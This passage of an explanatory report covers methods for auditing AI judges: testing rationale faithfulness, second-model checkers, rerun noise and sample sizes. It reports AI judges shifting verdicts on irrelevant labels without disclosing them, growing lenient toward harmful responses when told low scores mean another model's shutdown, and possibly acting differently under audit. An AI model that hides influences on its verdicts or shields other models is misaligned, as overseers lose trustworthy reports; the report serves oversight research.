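A rationale might still describe a stable tendency, in which case it would help to predict later verdicts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, though with classification tasks instead of comparisons of answers. In one task, a model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient whose profile differs in at most two features. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share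 of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is decent evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its behavior that an outsider would have trouble supplying.

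The gains are averages, and some explanations did harm. For the models whose figures the paper lists individually, 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. After the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though the same principle still called for continuing.

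Developers could try to give an AI judge a memory by pasting its earlier reasons into the prompt as rules, but the judge might not follow them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model wrote two responses for each rule in a rubric, one meant to satisfy the rule and one meant to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs to check the contrast. Across 493 usable pairs, the AI judge's verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7%, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in 44.4%. Weak writing by the small model may explain some of these failures, but putting a rule in the prompt clearly doesn't ensure that the judge applies it.

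Training might strengthen the connection between reasons and later behavior. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) runs a model on two related inputs and rewards reasoning on one that makes its answer to the other easier to predict. This is close to what an overseer would want from a commitment, but such improvements may not carry over to new settings. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

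Until such training works reliably, the overseer has to keep the rationales and test them. To test a stated reason, the overseer turns it into a rule (such as "prefer the shorter answer when both are accurate"), finds other pairs of answers that the rule covers, and counts how often the judge's verdicts follow it.

### Using a second AI as a checker

Nobody can read thousands of rationales per training step, so an overseer might have another model check them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how much such a check depends on the question the second model has to answer. The study covers explanations of decisions made by fixed rules, including US rules for public housing, food assistance and student aid. Because the rules are exact, a program can compute whether an explanation would help the person who receives it.

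In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets over the limit and already owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough to disqualify it. A model's explanation, that the family's assets are too high, is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, the agency will turn it down because of the home. The explanation therefore fails Arunkumar V's test, which requires that changing the cited facts could reverse the decision.

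Three AI judges rated explanations by 20 models on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated whether the reasons were correct, whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The last three columns of the table show how often each rating was higher for a randomly chosen explanation that passes the test than for one that fails it. Ties count as half, and random guessing would score 0.50.

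| AI judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness rating | Outcome rating | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The weak results for correctness are partly expected, because a true reason can be useless to the family. But the correctness ratings also barely tracked whether the explanations cited a reason that applied, scoring only 0.54 to 0.56. The AI judges approved nearly all the explanations. The results for the quality ratings are inflated because the same prompt had just asked about the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna rated the quality of the same explanations in a separate request, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

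For an overseer, this means that a second AI's approval is weak evidence that a rationale is correct. A prediction that someone can check would be more useful. The second AI could read the rationale and predict whether the AI judge would still choose B if both answers were the same length. The developer would then edit the answers, run the AI judge again and score the prediction. Scoring is essential because Qwen3.8-27B was much worse at the outcome question than the other two, and only the exact rules revealed this. An AI judge has no exact rules to compute from, but its verdicts on edited pairs can be used instead.

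Adding one sentence that told models to name every rule behind a denial also raised the share of passing explanations, by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The frontier models had little room to improve, so they gained at most 5 points. An overseer could likewise ask an AI judge to list everything that counted toward its verdict, though this may produce a longer list of respectable reasons that still omits the label.

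Agreement between two AI judges is another poor substitute for a test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid AI judge must ignore edits that don't affect the relevant quality and react to small edits that do. The seven AI judges they tested usually noticed when a claim became broader but largely missed when it was stated with stronger commitment. They also built simple classifiers that used only surface form, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Two AI judges could therefore agree often because both respond to the same surface features.

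Human reviewers have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) examined which qualities predict people's preferences among answers to mathematical and logical questions. Correctness and completeness were among the best predictors, but so was plausibility, defined as sounding right regardless of truth.

### An audit in four steps

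The three methods from the study of courts fit together because each one supplies what the next needs. An audit of an AI judge could run as follows:

1. **Find suspects.** Code a few thousand ordinary verdicts for traits such as length, tone and author labels, and see which ones predict the winner after accounting for quality.
2. **Test them with case pairs.** Swap or edit one suspected cue at a time and judge each pair again. Judge other pairs twice with no change, to measure rerun noise.
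3. **Check disclosure.** Where the cue reliably changes the verdict, count how many rationales name it as a reason.
4. **Locate the path.** Swap rationales between the two versions of a case, cutting each one off before it names a winner, to see how much of the effect passes through the text.

If most of a label's effect on the verdict passes through the rationale, better reasons could produce better verdicts, and a rule against mentioning or rewarding status might help. If the label mostly bypasses the rationale, correcting the rationale will do little, and the developer has to hide the label or retrain the AI judge. Hiding the label is safer in either case, though a developer can't do the same with an answer's length.

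Asking for more structured reasons is not a reliable fix. For all five small models in the label tests by Tapwal and colleagues, a prompt that led the model through named criteria shifted more verdicts toward the favored label than the ordinary prompt did. The shift was as high as 71%, though part of it may have come from position.

Audit cases should come from the AI judge's real work where possible. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested models on 3,000 invented decisions in which only irrelevant details, such as names or universities, differed. GPT-5.2 changed its decisions in response to such details more often in another 300 cases based on real criminal records than in the invented ones. An audit that uses only invented cases may therefore underestimate a bias.

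### How many pairs the audit needs

The audit first needs an estimate of how often the AI judge changes its verdict on identical inputs, because this rate varies widely. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four AI judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while the highest rate for any of the four was 9.7%. In the pilot studies, the rates were 3% to 8%. At temperature 1, the two AI judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed about 14% of their verdicts on average, and one of them changed 56% on a single reasoning question.

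The noise is also concentrated in a minority of pairs. For Ayyagari's main AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the noise rate was about 5% overall but about 40% among pairs whose verdict ever changed. Those pairs are mostly close calls, which are also the best pairs for detecting a bias. The noise estimate should therefore come from the same kinds of pairs as the test. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

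Suppose that an AI judge changes 8% of its verdicts when nothing changes and 13% when someone swaps the labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.13 × 0.87 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ (0.13 − 0.08)² ≈ 590

The audit would judge 590 pairs twice with the labels swapped and another 590 twice without a change, for 2,360 verdicts in all. The required number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

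| Verdicts that change when labels swap | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Pairs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 8% | 54 |
| 18% | 8% | 170 |
| 13% | 8% | 590 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |

The published label experiments with 100 pairs could thus detect large effects but would often miss a small one in this kind of comparison. An audit also needs more pairs if it tests many cues. Testing 20 harmless cues at a 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average. Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects for this but raises the number of pairs needed from 590 to about 1,100.

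A test that considers the direction of the changes takes fewer runs. If noise moves 4% of verdicts each way and the label moves another 5% in the direction it favors, then 9% of verdicts move in that direction and 4% move the other way. McNemar's test compares those two counts, and can detect the difference with about 400 pairs and no separate rerun condition. It would miss a cue that pushes equal numbers of verdicts in opposite directions, so an audit with enough budget should run both tests.

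Because of noise, disclosure is harder to measure than bias. In the 590 pairs above, about 77 verdicts change when the labels swap, but noise alone would change about 47. Even an AI judge that always disclosed the label's influence would therefore mention it in only about 38% of the 77. So the audit has to run each version several times and keep the pairs in which the label clearly changes the win rate.

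Finding no mentions of a label in a sample of rationales also doesn't prove that the judge never mentions it. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped dates on factual answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts shifted by 13 points and none of its rationales mentioned the dates. If none of 100 rationales mentions the label, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no mentions is about 5% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 rationales. If the label decides the verdict in only 5% of pairs, collecting 100 rationales where it mattered requires testing about 2,000 pairs.

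### Unsuspected cues and recognizable tests

Case pairs can test only the cues that somebody thought of. Karvonen and colleagues partly solve this with a pipeline that starts from odd behavior instead of a list of suspected cues. A model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and flags something unexpected. It then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measures how often the behavior occurs after each one, and proposes an explanation. Each investigation costs roughly $1 to $2.

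In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Few auditors would have thought to test the names. The researchers haven't applied the pipeline to AI judges, where the odd behavior might be a judge choosing an answer that most people reject. The pipeline would also miss a bias that produces ordinary-looking verdicts.

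An AI judge might also behave differently in an audit than in training. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) give some reason to worry about this in *Context Over Content*. They had three AI judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Without changing the responses, they added a sentence to the instructions about what would happen to the model that wrote the responses. For example, low scores would lead to its retraining or permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

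The AI judges generally became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful responses that DeepSeek-R1-32B labeled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 reasoning traces that DeepSeek wrote under these conditions. Each AI judge saw each version only once, so noise may account for some of the smaller shifts. But noise of around 8% would not easily explain the largest shift, which involves about 15 of 150 responses.

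This experiment shows that one sentence about the purpose of a verdict can change the verdict without any sign of this in the reasoning, but it didn't test whether AI judges recognize audits. An auditor can make recognition less likely by mixing test pairs into ordinary training batches, with the same instructions and the kinds of labels found in the real data. This doesn't eliminate the risk, because the edit itself may look unnatural.

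### Current positions on written reasoning

Researchers at the leading laboratories use models' written reasoning for oversight without treating it as a full account of what a model does. Anthropic said in its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues, who include a Google DeepMind researcher, think that earlier tests made the problem worse by looking only for failures. Those tests depend on tricking a model or catching its reasoning errors, so they find fewer failures as models improve, even if the explanations remain incomplete. They argue that written explanations are imperfect but informative, and that researchers will still be able to measure how well explanations predict behavior as models get stronger.

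Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also judge explanations by whether they predict what a model will do. They say that even their own pipeline's explanations are often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases, and they base their scores only on the measured effects of the edits. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict an edit's effects better than it could from the conversation alone. Reading internal activity is therefore not yet an easy solution to the problem of unreliable explanations.

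Training a model to predict how edits would change its own behavior worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. A developer might eventually be able to ask an AI judge whether its verdict would change without the label and get a useful answer. For now, it is simpler to remove the label and see whether the verdict changes, as Karvonen and colleagues say of making the edits in their own task.

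Gupta and colleagues are more pessimistic, and conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect the kind of bias they found. This is compatible with the positive results from Mayne and colleagues, because an explanation can improve predictions about patients by naming legitimate grounds for a diagnosis, such as age or chest pain, while the same model can still leave out an influence that should not affect the decision. Arunkumar V would avoid the problem where possible by building explanations directly from the rules that made the decision. Developers can do this when an AI judge fills in a scoresheet and a fixed formula picks the winner, but they would still have to test what determined the scores.
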